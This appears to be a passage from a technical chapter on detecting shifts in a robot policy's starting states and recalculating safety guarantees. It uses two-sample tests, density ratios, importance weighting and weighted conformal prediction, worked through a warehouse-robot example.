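Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies by running them. Pooled over the 15 tasks, the limit on the share of episodes over budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that copied the entire log. Those runs used the benchmarks' standard starts, and the main experiments on OGSRL and the shield also kept the original problem's starts. None of the three measured what happens when a policy learned from one mix of starts begins from another.

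## Detecting unfamiliar starts before deployment

Engineers can compare the starting states at a new site with the certified ones without putting the policy in control, because starting states exist before the policy acts. They collect a sample of starts from the site, choose features to describe them, test whether the sample differs from the certified one, and find which starts account for any difference. Then they decide whether to deploy the policy, restrict it to some starts, or gather more evidence.

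### Collecting starts from the site

At the customer's warehouse, the engineers might record each crate's location and weight, the floor's slope and wetness, and the lighting. The people who move crates there produce such starts every day, but the robot may face different ones. Staff may carry awkward loads by hand today and leave them to the robot later, so a log of today's forklift jobs would omit them. Sometimes the policy also affects where episodes start. A robot that begins each delivery where the last one ended may often start at the foot of a ramp because it tends to stop there. A sample taken without the robot would not include those starts.

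Sample size determines which rare starts a sample is likely to contain. If a type of start makes up a share r of deployment, the chance that n independent starts all miss it is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1%, engineers need 299 starts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of that type. For r = 0.1%, they need 2,995. If there are ten types at 1% each, a sample of 299 will miss at least one of them about 40% of the time, and engineers need 528 starts for a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

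Seeing a type of start once gives only a rough idea of how common it is. If exactly one of 299 starts is on a lift platform, the 95% confidence interval for the share of lift starts runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%. All these figures assume that the starts are independent. A sample of 299 starts from one dry week may contain no wet floors, even at a site where it rains on a third of days.

### Choosing a representation

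A starting state may include a camera image with thousands of pixels, and many tests work poorly on raw data of that size. Engineers therefore reduce each start to a shorter list of numbers. They can pick measurements by hand, such as the slope, the load and the distance to the nearest shelf, or take the numbers from inside a neural network, possibly the policy itself.

The features a test measures determine which differences it can find. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a change in the initial-state distribution as a separate type of shift. In its example, an agent on a grid starts on the right side instead of the bottom, while the target and obstacles stay in place. If the target were in the middle of a square grid, a test that measured only the distance to the target would find no change.

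Learned features can also conceal a change. In an example from *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a robot learns from demonstrations in which the colours of the table and bowl change in three stages. A shift detector quickly finds the change in the raw images and in the features of a policy trained in the standard way, but not in features trained to hide it. These features are trained this way because a policy that ignores colour should work on tables of any colour.

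Conditions the policy ignores, such as moisture on the floor, can still affect the robot. Engineers who take their features from the policy should therefore add physical measurements of the site.

### Testing for a difference

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares two samples by measuring how similar pairs of starts are. The measure of similarity is a function called a *kernel*. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, equals 1 for identical starts and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains, the calculation compares averages within and between the samples:

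MMD² = (average within p) + (average within q) − 2 × (average between p and q).

If the distributions p and q are the same, starts from different samples are on average as similar to each other as starts from the same sample, so the terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only when p and q are identical.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under p and its average under q, over all functions up to a certain size in a class that the kernel defines. The Wasserstein distance has the same form but limits how steep the function can be instead.

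In the warehouse, suppose the kernel is 1 for two starts of the same type and 0 otherwise. Its average value is 0.818 for pairs drawn from p, 0.380 for pairs drawn from q, and 0.471 for pairs with one start from each, so MMD² is 0.818 + 0.380 − 2 × 0.471 = 0.256.

Even two samples from the same distribution differ slightly, so the engineers need a threshold. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that kernel tests differ mainly in the quantity they calculate and how they set this threshold. In a permutation test, engineers pool the samples, shuffle the labels that record which site each start came from, and calculate the MMD again. If they do this 999 times and the original value is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

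Testing each feature separately is simpler. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. With 32 features, the *Bonferroni correction* keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% by raising an alarm only if at least one feature's p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the distributions were the same.) But separate tests can miss a change in how features combine. If the customer has the usual number of ramps and heavy loads but puts the heavy loads on the ramps, neither feature's own distribution changes.

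A *classifier two-sample test* trains a model on half of the data to predict which site a start came from, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If p and q are the same, no classifier can beat chance on new starts. With equal numbers from each site, the highest possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV(p, q),

because the best guess for any start is the site where it is more common. For the warehouse this is 70%. A classifier that guessed at random would get 21 or more of 30 starts right only about 2% of the time, so a small sample is often enough to detect this shift.

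To help locate the difference, engineers can also sort the starts by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new site, then inspect the highest-ranked ones. At the customer's site, a good classifier would rank the ramp starts near the top.

### Estimating the density ratio

A classifier's output can also become an estimate of w. Suppose the engineers train it on n_p certified starts and n_q starts from the new site, and let g(s) be its estimate of the chance that a start s came from the new site. For a well-calibrated classifier, g/(1 − g) is the ratio of new to old starts at s. The expected numbers of each are n_q × q(s) and n_p × p(s), so

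w(s) = (n_p/n_q) × g(s)/(1 − g(s)).

With 1,000 starts from each site, the engineers would expect 300 ramps from the new site and 10 from the old one. For ramps, g should then be 300/310 = 0.968, and the formula gives 30.

Large ratios are very sensitive to small errors in g. If g were 0.988 instead of 0.968, the estimate would be 82, although the classifier would be just as accurate at telling the sites apart. The estimate also varies by chance, because the 1,000 certified starts will usually include between 5 and 16 ramps. With 300 ramps in the new sample, that range gives estimated ratios from 19 to 60.

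The method fails when the samples of old and new starts barely overlap. A flexible classifier can then separate them perfectly, so its output approaches 0 for every old start and 1 for every new one, and the estimated ratios approach zero and infinity. How extreme the estimates become depends on how long the classifier is trained and how strongly training penalises extreme outputs, rather than on the real ratio.

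Engineers can catch some of these failures by checking that the estimated ratios average about 1 over the certified starts, as true ratios do. For example, a sample of 100 certified starts has a 37% chance of containing no ramps. If it contains none, the estimated ratios for its aisles and docks would average about 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the share of deployment starts that the sample doesn't cover. An average near 1 doesn't prove that each ratio is right, because errors can cancel. If engineers use the ratios to reweight their old test results, any remaining errors carry over to the recalculated failure rate.

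### Scoring individual starts

A *novelty score* rates one start at a time, whereas a two-sample test needs a whole sample, so engineers can also use the score to stop the robot before a single unusual delivery. A distance-based score measures how far a start is from the most similar starts in the certified sample. A density model estimates p and flags any start where the estimate is below a threshold.

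*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of density model for keeping a policy close to the logged data during offline training. The simplest, kernel density estimation, places a small bump around every recorded point and adds up the bumps. The other four are neural networks. One of these, a normalising flow, learns a reversible transformation that turns the data into a bell curve. The density at a point is the height of the bell curve at the transformed point, multiplied by how much the transformation stretches space around the original point.

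Different models produce densities on very different scales, so engineers must set a separate threshold for each, as Tumay and colleagues do with validation data. In one of their comparisons, the kernel estimates were concentrated in a large spike, which makes it hard to tell familiar points from unfamiliar ones.

Setting a threshold also requires enough familiar examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from familiar runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task but only 10 for a real robot. Ten runs are too few for a false alarm rate of 5%, because even with the threshold at the highest of the ten scores, the next familiar run has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it. A 5% rate requires at least 19 familiar runs, or 19 familiar starts if the detector scores starts.

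A novelty score does not estimate w because it does not depend on q. A start that is rare at both sites has a low density but can have a w near 1.

### Missed differences and harmless ones

A test may find no difference simply because it had too little data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how often this happens in an early benchmark of shift detection. They used small images of handwritten digits and of animals and vehicles. In some trials they rotated the images or added noise, and in others they removed images of one class. The best method ran a separate test on each output probability of an image classifier. At the 5% significance level, it detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier two-sample test detected 21% and 67%. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the best method's detection rate was 25% from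 100 images and 66% from 10,000.

The trials that removed images of one class are the most similar to the warehouse example, since they changed how often familiar cases occurred without adding new ones. The best method detected only 7% of these changes from 100 images and 40% from 1,000. For strongly rotated, shifted and enlarged images, the figures were 70% and 97%.

Engineers who already know which starts to look for can do much better. If they decide in advance to count ramps, 20 starts from the customer's site are enough. Two or more ramps would appear in 1.7% of 20-start samples from the certified mix and 99% of those from the customer's mix.

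General tests are weakest when a new type of start is rare. Suppose again that 1% of deliveries at another site begin on a lift platform and the rest follow the certified mix. With the simple kernel, MMD² is about 0.00018, and the average estimate doesn't reach the 5% threshold until each sample contains about 5,000 starts. The most accurate classifier is right 50.5% of the time, which is significant only with about 27,000 held-out starts. But someone who looked through a list of 299 starts from that site would have a 95% chance of finding at least one on a lift platform.

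An ordinary test assumes that the distributions are the same until the data contradict this, so passing it isn't evidence that they are similar. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests that can provide this evidence, because their starting assumption is that the distributions differ by more than a chosen margin. Engineers still have to relate that margin to safety. If every lift start fails, the failure rate can be twice the certified 1% even when the MMD² is only 0.00018.

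The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as dangerous. Given enough data, a test will detect trivial changes. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but it did not noticeably harm the classifier. In another of their experiments, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a full rotation and evaluated it on photographs from the other half. The statistical tests found a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

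One suggested way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to hand-label the images that the site classifier most confidently assigns to the new distribution, then check the original model's accuracy on them. For a robot, engineers could run the policy, in a simulator or under supervision, from the starts that a similar classifier most confidently marks as new. The share of these runs that fail would not estimate the failure rate at deployment, because the method deliberately picks unusual starts.

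### Detectors based on the policy's results

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count a new distribution as a shift only if the policy's average cost is higher there than on the training distribution, regardless of how much the inputs differ.

They begin with an upper limit on the training cost, C, calculated from the training environments. The policy then runs in n new environments. Let C′ be its average cost there, with each cost between 0 and 1. If the true average cost were no higher than before, the chance of a result at least this bad would be at most

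exp(−2n(C′ − C)²), for C′ above C.

When this number is small, the engineers can conclude that the policy does worse in the new environments. A similar calculation with a lower limit on the training cost can show that the policy does no worse. If neither calculation is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown". Another version uses confidence intervals and lets engineers set maximum rates for false alarms and missed shifts.

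Farid and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, with an upper limit of 10% on its failure rate. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on the real robot. They also varied the mug's starting position. As they widened the range of positions, the real arm failed more often, and both detectors raised an alarm once the range reached 50 cm.

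In a second task, a simulated drone flew between obstacles. One change to the obstacles barely affected the policy's average performance. Two general detectors based on the network's output confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets from this harmless shift, while the task-driven method flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the task-driven method also detected the effect of a strong fan. No detector that relied on the policy's outputs could have found this effect, because the policy's only input was a depth image, which doesn't show wind.

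The disadvantage is that the policy has to run at the new site, and usually has to fail there, before the alarm sounds. If the warehouse robot's failure rate has risen from 1% to 30%, the formula needs about 18 runs, including five or six failures, to trigger the alarm. An exact binomial calculation is much more sensitive when the certified rate is this low. Two failures in 18 runs would be enough, because a robot with a 1% failure rate has only a 1.4% chance of failing at least twice in that many runs.

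Showing that the robot does no worse at the new site is much harder. Even if the lower limit on the old failure rate were the full 1%, the method would need about 15,000 failure-free runs. Certifying from scratch that the failure rate at the new site is below 1% takes 299 failure-free runs.

### Recent comparisons on robot policies

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) test whether a simple classifier can recognise an unfamiliar start from the first image and the instruction, before the robot moves. They gave 500 familiar starts and 1,400 altered ones, across ten simulated tasks, to a model called OpenVLA. The classifier flagged 84.6% of the altered starts and 6.2% of the familiar ones. It flagged 100% of the starts with changed camera angles, 93.5% of those with changed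 robot starting positions and 61% of those with rearranged objects.

At these rates, about 85% of alarms are correct when unfamiliar starts make up 30% of deployment, but only about 12% are correct when they make up 1%.

The classifier scored an altered start above a familiar one 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a score based on the distance to the nearest familiar start. But the classifier had trained on the same seven kinds of alteration, and only the tasks were new to it. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that testing on kinds of shift left out of training is the only way to tell whether a monitor predicts failure or just recognises a familiar disturbance. The distance score is therefore the better guide to how a detector might handle a new kind of start.

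The robot succeeded from 751 of the 1,400 altered starts. It failed in 51% of runs from starts the classifier flagged and 21% of runs from those it missed, so a flag indicated a higher risk of failure but did not reliably predict it. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions of failure improved once the robot was moving. After 60 actions, a failed run had an 85% chance of having a higher risk score than a successful one, up from 69% after ten actions.

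*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors that monitor the whole run. Changing the robot's initial state cut the policy's success rate from 79% to 39%. The table gives the results for those starts.

| Detector | What it measures | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Density of the observations | 99% | 51% |
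| RND-OE | Novelty of the observations | 99% | 54% |
| STAC | Consistency between successive plans | 68% | 27% |
| ACE | Spread of the planned actions | 72% | 20% |
| VFD | Disagreement between two copies of the policy | 91% | 35% |

The density and novelty scores flagged nearly every failure, but also about half of the successes. VFD, the method Römer and colleagues propose, compares two versions of the policy trained separately on the same data. The two versions tend to agree where the data determine what to do, even in an unfamiliar scene. On a real robot with new objects in the background, VFD flagged only 13% of successes but missed 40% of failures. The density score flagged 51% of successes and missed 10% of failures.

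The best detector depends on how much harm false alarms and missed failures would cause. *EqC* (2026) argues that a detector should respond to failure rather than novelty, because robots also fail in familiar scenes when an object slips or small errors build up, and because false alarms make people take over unnecessarily. This is reasonable for a robot that can stop safely mid-task. If one mistake can send the robot over a ledge, engineers may prefer checking half of the harmless starts by hand to missing a dangerous one.

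### Deciding whether to proceed

Engineers should choose their criteria before they see the data, so they aren't tempted to adjust them afterwards. Suppose the new site's mix of known types matches the certified mix, and 299 starts include nothing unfamiliar. Then, at 95% confidence, unseen types make up less than 1% of deployment starts. If the robot fails on all of those, a certified failure rate of 1% rises to at most 2%, with a further 5% chance that this bound is wrong. If that is acceptable, the robot can start work.

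The mix of starting states may change later, so the engineers should repeat the comparison. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold for each test would reduce that chance.

At the original customer's site, the engineers could restrict the robot to aisle and dock starts and leave ramp starts to people. Aisles would then make up 71% of its starts and docks 29%. The largest density ratio would fall from 30 to 3.2, so a 1% certificate would limit the failure rate to 3.2% instead of 30%. The robot could still cross ramps during deliveries, because the certificate covers complete episodes from the permitted starts.

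The restriction works only if the engineers can recognise a ramp start. A rule based on a map of the building might never miss one. Suppose they instead use a camera with the error rates that Zhu and colleagues found for changed robot positions. The detector would miss 6.5% of ramp starts and wrongly reject 6.2% of the others, so ramp starts would make up 2.9% of the starts it accepted. The limit on the failure rate would be about 3.1% if the detector were equally likely to miss every ramp start, but just under 6% if it always missed the same ramps.

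If the customer needs the robot to work from ramps, the engineers have to test it there. With 299 runs from ramp starts without a failure, they could certify a failure rate below 1% for ramp starts alone. If the robot fails too often, it needs more training, and a detector can help choose which starts to train on. Römer and colleagues measured how much two versions of a policy disagreed about the first image of each candidate start, without running either version. They favoured tasks with high average disagreement and asked an expert to demonstrate each chosen task from the start where the versions disagreed most. After 150 demonstrations on three real tasks, average success was 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method.

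Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks. Choosing the start within a task by uncertainty rather than at random added 3.4 percentage points to the success rate in simulation. Römer and colleagues also warn that some scenes look simple but are hard for the policy, for example because objects touch in complicated ways. A ramp with a slippery patch could be such a scene, so the engineers should include demonstrations from some randomly chosen ramp starts.

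## Recalculating the guarantee for the new starts

The engineers may be able to certify the robot for a new site using episodes they have already run. Each episode has a recorded start and outcome, and only the mix of starts has changed. If the engineers know the density ratio w, or can estimate it from samples of starts, they can weight each old episode by how much more or less common its start is at the new site.

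### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* multiplies each recorded outcome by w at the episode's starting state. With n certified episodes, the estimated failure rate at deployment is

R̂_q = (1/n) × Σ w(sᵢ) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it did not. Over many samples, this estimate averages to the true rate R_q, because p(s) × w(s) = q(s).

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 certified episodes, of which 900 started in aisles, 90 at docks and 10 on ramps. Ten episodes failed: seven from aisles, two from docks and one from a ramp. The weighted failures add up to 7 × 0.56 + 2 × 2.22 + 1 × 30 = 38.3, so the estimated failure rate at the customer's site is 3.8%, compared with 1% on the old mix. Without the one ramp failure, the estimate for the customer's site would be 0.8%.

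Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) applied these weights to fitting statistical models. They matter when no model in the chosen class is exactly right. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on where most of the points are, so a line fitted to the old points may fit the new ones badly. If the class contains the true curve, the weights are unnecessary because ordinary fitting approaches that curve as the data grow. A single failure rate for all starts likewise depends on where the starts are, unless every start is equally dangerous.

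### How much 1,000 episodes are worth

A weighted estimate can be far off in any one sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), show that the second moment of w, E_p[w²] = 1 + χ², limits how much the weighted outcomes can vary. For the warehouse, this second moment is 9.72. If every type of start had a 3% chance of failure, one weighted outcome would have a variance of 0.03 × 9.72 − 0.03² = 0.29. The standard error from 1,000 old episodes would be 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points from 1,000 episodes at the customer's site.

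The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of episodes:

n_eff = (Σ w(sᵢ))² / Σ w(sᵢ)².

For the 1,000 warehouse episodes, the effective sample size is 1,000²/9,722, or about 103. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe the formula as a popular heuristic. In the example above, 103 episodes from the new site would give the same standard error of 1.7 points, but the formula is accurate there only because every start is equally dangerous. Suppose the overall failure rate at the new site were still 3%, but all the failures came from ramp starts. The old episodes would then give only as much precision as about 32 new ones. If all the failures came from aisle starts instead, they would give as much as about 1,850, because the old sample contains more aisle starts than 1,000 episodes from the new site would.

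The formula can also make a poor sample look good. A sample of 100 certified episodes with 91 aisle starts, nine dock starts and no ramp starts has an effective size of 69, while a typical sample of 100 has an effective size of about 10. The figure is higher because the sample lacks ramp starts, which have the largest weights.

In the sample of 1,000, the ten ramp episodes have 30% of the total weight. Even if none of them failed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure from a ramp is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%, which adds 0.30 × 26% = 7.8 percentage points to the limit for the customer's site. If the other 990 episodes were also free of failures, the limit for the whole site would be the same 7.8%, because at any higher failure rate a test with these starts would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, wherever the failures occurred. Treating the 1,000 episodes as 103 failure-free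 runs from the customer's site would give a limit of 2.9%, which is much too low.

Weighting improves little on the simple ratio bound here. A thousand runs without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for the old mix, and multiplying by 30 gives 9.0%. Weighting helps more when some episodes have failed and the engineers know which starts led to the failures. If only ten aisle episodes had failed, the limit on the old mix would be 1.7% and the ratio bound would be 51%. Setting a separate limit for each of the three types of start, with the 5% chance of error divided equally among them, would give 12%.

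More ramp episodes would help most. Another 100 clean episodes from ramps would lower the limit from 7.8% to 0.8%, while another 9,000 clean episodes from the old mix would lower it only to 0.9%.

When starts do not fall into a few types, the engineers can use a general bound from Cortes and colleagues. With confidence 1 − δ,

R_q ≤ R̂_q + 2w_max ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √[2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/n].

For 1,000 warehouse episodes and 95% confidence, the last two terms add 30 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 600,000 episodes.

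The second moment of the importance weights can also be infinite. If starting distances follow a bell curve at both sites, it is finite only when the spread in the data is more than about 71% of the spread at deployment. Cortes and colleagues trained a simple classifier with importance weights on simulated data like this. When the data had 0.3 times the spread of the target, a few extreme points had nearly all the weight, and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the spread, the error fell fairly quickly. The effective sample size does not reliably reveal an infinite second moment, because it is finite for every sample.

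A common remedy is to cap the weights. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, notes that this reduces variance but introduces bias. For a safety certificate, the bias is dangerous because it makes the estimated failure rate too low. If 10% of ramp starts fail, ramps contribute three percentage points to the failure rate at the customer's site, but capping the weights at 5 would reduce their contribution to the estimate to half a point. To keep the limit valid, the engineers would have to treat the weight they removed as certain failure, which adds 25 points.

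### Conformal prediction

An average failure rate does not tell the engineers what to expect from a particular delivery. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a limit that a new case exceeds with at most a chosen probability, α. Suppose a model predicts from the starting state how much distance the robot will need to brake. The engineers want to add a safety margin that is too small in at most 10% of deliveries. The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

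1. Train the model on separate data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run n deliveries and record a *score* for each, here the actual braking distance minus the predicted one.
3. Add an infinite score to the list, to stand for the new delivery.
4. Choose the smallest score that is at least as large as 90% of the n + 1 scores on the list.

With 1,000 deliveries, the margin is the 901st smallest score. If the old and new deliveries come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. Its chance of being among the smallest 901 is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model needs a larger margin. The argument does require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new deliveries is equally likely.

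A change in starts breaks this condition. Suppose the 990 aisle and dock scores are all below 10 cm and the ten ramp scores are 22, 24, 26 and so on up to 40 cm. The margin, which is the 901st smallest score, is then below 10 cm. If ramp errors at the customer's site are similar, the margin will be too small for every ramp delivery. Ramp deliveries are 30% of the total there, and the guarantee allows the margin to be too small for only 10%.

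### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani and colleagues correct the margin by giving each score a share of the total weight. If s is the start of the new delivery, the score from delivery i gets the share

w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(s_n) + w(s)],

and the infinite score gets the same fraction with w(s) on top. The engineers then go up the list from the smallest score until the shares add up to at least 1 − α. The score they stop at is the margin.

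To see why this works, suppose the engineers have all n + 1 deliveries but don't know which one came from the new site. The probability that it was delivery i is proportional to q(sᵢ) times the product of p over all the other starts. That equals w(sᵢ) times the product of p over all n + 1 starts, which is the same for every i, so the probability is proportional to w(sᵢ). Any constant factor in w cancels, so the engineers need to know the ratio only up to a constant.

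For a new ramp start, the total weight is 1,030, and the infinite score and the individual ramp scores each make up 2.9% of it. The infinite score and the two largest ramp scores together make up 8.7%, and adding the third largest would bring this to 11.7%. The engineers can leave at most 10% of the weight above the margin, so the margin is the third-largest ramp score, 36 cm.

For an aisle start, the same calculation gives 34 cm, although every recorded aisle error was under 10 cm. The margin is this large because the guarantee covers the average delivery at the customer's site, not each type of start. A new ramp delivery has a 27% chance of exceeding a 36 cm margin, while aisle and dock deliveries would rarely exceed theirs. If the engineers want 90% coverage on ramps alone, they can apply the ordinary method to the ten ramp scores, which gives 40 cm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal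 Prediction* (2024) also describes localised methods, a compromise that gives more weight to scores from starts similar to the new one.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of new measurements should fall within the predicted limits. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% when the distribution stayed the same. When the researchers changed how often different inputs occurred, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%.

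But the weighted results varied more from one split to the next. This matters for a certificate because the 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, and the engineers have only one. True coverage typically differs from the target by about one percentage point with 1,000 equally weighted scores, and by about three with 103.

### When the weights are estimates

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighted method needs the exact ratio or a good approximation for correct coverage. Estimated weights, rescaled to average 1 under p, are exactly right for an imaginary site where starts occur in the estimated proportions. The guarantee holds at that site, and the chance of error at the real site is higher by at most the total variation distance between the two sites' start distributions. If the engineers again put the customer's ramp share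 10 percentage points too low and the aisle share 10 points too high, the distance is 0.10. A margin meant to fail in at most 10% of deliveries could then fail in up to 20%.

This argument requires the engineers to estimate the weights from different data than they use for calibration, and to decide where the robot will work before they see its results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution is fixed in advance, from *feedback covariate shift*, where it depends on the collected data. If the engineers assign the robot to the aisles it handled best in testing, they create feedback covariate shift, and the ordinary weights no longer apply.

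A *doubly robust* estimate adds a second source of information, a model g(s) of the chance of failure from each start. The engineers average g over starts from the new site, then add the weighted average of y − g from the old episodes:

estimate = (average of g over new starts) + (1/n) × Σ ŵ(sᵢ)[yᵢ − g(sᵢ)],

where ŵ is the estimated ratio. If g is right, the differences y − g average zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the second term corrects the errors in g.

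Suppose the true chance of failure is 10% on ramps and 1% elsewhere, so the failure rate at the customer's site is 3.7%. The model predicts 5% on ramps and correctly predicts 1% elsewhere, so its average over the new starts is 2.2%. The correct weight of 30 would add the missing 1.5 points. An estimated weight of 20 would add only one point, for a total of 3.2%. The remaining error of half a point is the product of the model's five-point error on ramps, the weight's error of 10, and the 1% share of ramps in the old data.

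Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, prove a doubly robust result for policies that choose whom to treat, for example with a new drug. They limit the probability that the policy treats someone who would have done better without treatment. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so their method calibrates on observable substitutes for harm. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds exactly for any sample size. In records of ordinary practice, researchers must estimate how likely each person was to receive treatment. Any excess in the harm rate above the chosen limit then shrinks to zero as the data grow, if either the model of treatment or the models of outcomes become accurate. If both kinds of model improve at the slow rates typical of flexible models, the excess still shrinks at the faster rate typical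 of simple ones.

This result does not directly solve the warehouse problem. It assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, although Jin and Egami say the method can extend to covariate shift. For records of ordinary practice, the guarantee is also asymptotic, so it offers little assurance for a sample with ten ramp episodes. The failure model and the density ratio would both depend on those ten, so both could easily be wrong at once.

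### Allowing for a bounded shift

Engineers can also keep the ordinary method and calibrate it more strictly, which avoids estimating weights. If the total variation distance between p and q is at most d, a margin calibrated to fail in at most α − d of deliveries on the old mix will fail in at most α on the new one. For a site where 1% of deliveries start on a lift platform and the rest follow the old mix, calibrating to a 9% failure rate guarantees at most 10%. At the original customer's site, d is 0.40, which is greater than 0.10, so this method can't guarantee a 10% limit there.

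A limit on the density ratio works better there. Calibrating at 10%/30, or 0.33%, gives the 998th smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is 36 cm. This margin is as good as the weighted margin for a ramp start, but only because the starts with the highest ratio also have the largest errors. If the largest errors came from aisles, the weighted margin could be much smaller.

In either approach, what matters is the distribution of the cases used for calibration, and these may not be starts. The quadcopter warning system in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* calibrates its alerts on the states in which earlier runs became unsafe. Let F be the distribution of these error states during data collection and F̃ their distribution at deployment, with total variation distance d. For N recorded errors and an allowed miss rate ε, the share of failures that the system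 catches is at least

1 − ε − [N/(N + 1)] × (2d − d²).

(The paper prints the inequality in the opposite direction, an evident misprint.)

Suppose the 25 recorded collisions were drawn from an even mix of collisions with two pillars, and the mix at deployment is 60% to 40%. Then d is at most 0.10, and the limit on missed failures rises from ε = 5% to 23%. A more direct argument gives a tighter limit of 15%. The recorded errors determine the alert region before the new failure happens, so changing the distribution of that failure can raise its chance of falling outside the region by at most d.

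The starting states affect this guarantee only through the errors they lead to. If a quadcopter starts further from the obstacles but still hits them in the same places and proportions, d is zero, however different the starts are. The errors can also shift more than the starts do. Suppose the warehouse robot fails from 10% of ramp starts and 0.5% of others, and that the two kinds of failure look different. Ramp failures then make up 17% of all failures on the old mix and 90% at the customer's site, so the shift in errors is 0.73, while the shift in starts is 0.40.

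New starts can make failures more common, so more episodes can fail without warning even if the warning system's miss rate stays the same. If the system misses 5% of failures and the failure rate rises from 1% to 30%, the share of episodes that fail without warning rises from 0.05% to 1.5%.

### Certificates for controllers with learned models

Some controllers use conformal prediction to decide how cautiously to act. A *control barrier function* h is a function of the state that is positive or zero inside a safe region and negative outside it. The controller allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast as it approaches zero, so the system never leaves the region. Identifying these actions requires a model of the dynamics. If the model is learned, the controller must leave a margin r for the model's errors.

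*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* calibrates r on sampled starting states. The system runs from each start, and the score is the largest model error during the run. A conformal limit on these scores gives a margin that covers an entire new run with probability at least 1 − α. If the margin covers the run and the start was inside the safe region, the run stays safe.

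But the margin is valid only for the controller that produced the scores, and using the margin changes the controller. In one of the paper's examples, the controller used for calibration is always safe, but a new controller built with the calibrated margin always leaves the safe region.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) had addressed a similar problem, in which a self-driving car plans using predictions of a pedestrian who reacts to the car. Both papers use *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which raises the conformal limit by the most that any score could increase. For the barrier controller, this increase is at most a constant times the largest difference between the old and new controllers' actions. The constant depends on how sharply the dynamics, the model and the controller respond to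 small changes, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run.

The guarantee is also stricter than the ordinary one, because it holds for the particular calibration sample with confidence 1 − δ. To achieve this, the method replaces α with the smaller value

α − √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].

At 95% confidence, this is positive only with at least 150 starting states for α = 10%, or about 15,000 for α = 1%.

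One test used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and 200 calibration runs in each of 20 rounds. The margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs when calibrated once, 87.2% when recalibrated without the extra allowance, and 99.8% with the full method. All three methods kept every run safe, so the test shows that the full method makes the margin reliable but not that it prevents collisions. Covering the error is enough to keep a run safe, but a run can also stay safe when the error exceeds the margin.

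The added allowance covers changes in the controller but not in the starts. The dynamics in this analysis are deterministic, so a run's score depends only on its start and the controller. Engineers could therefore weight the scores by w if the starts change. Without weighting, a 10% chance of exceeding the margin could rise to 100% once the largest density ratio reached 10.

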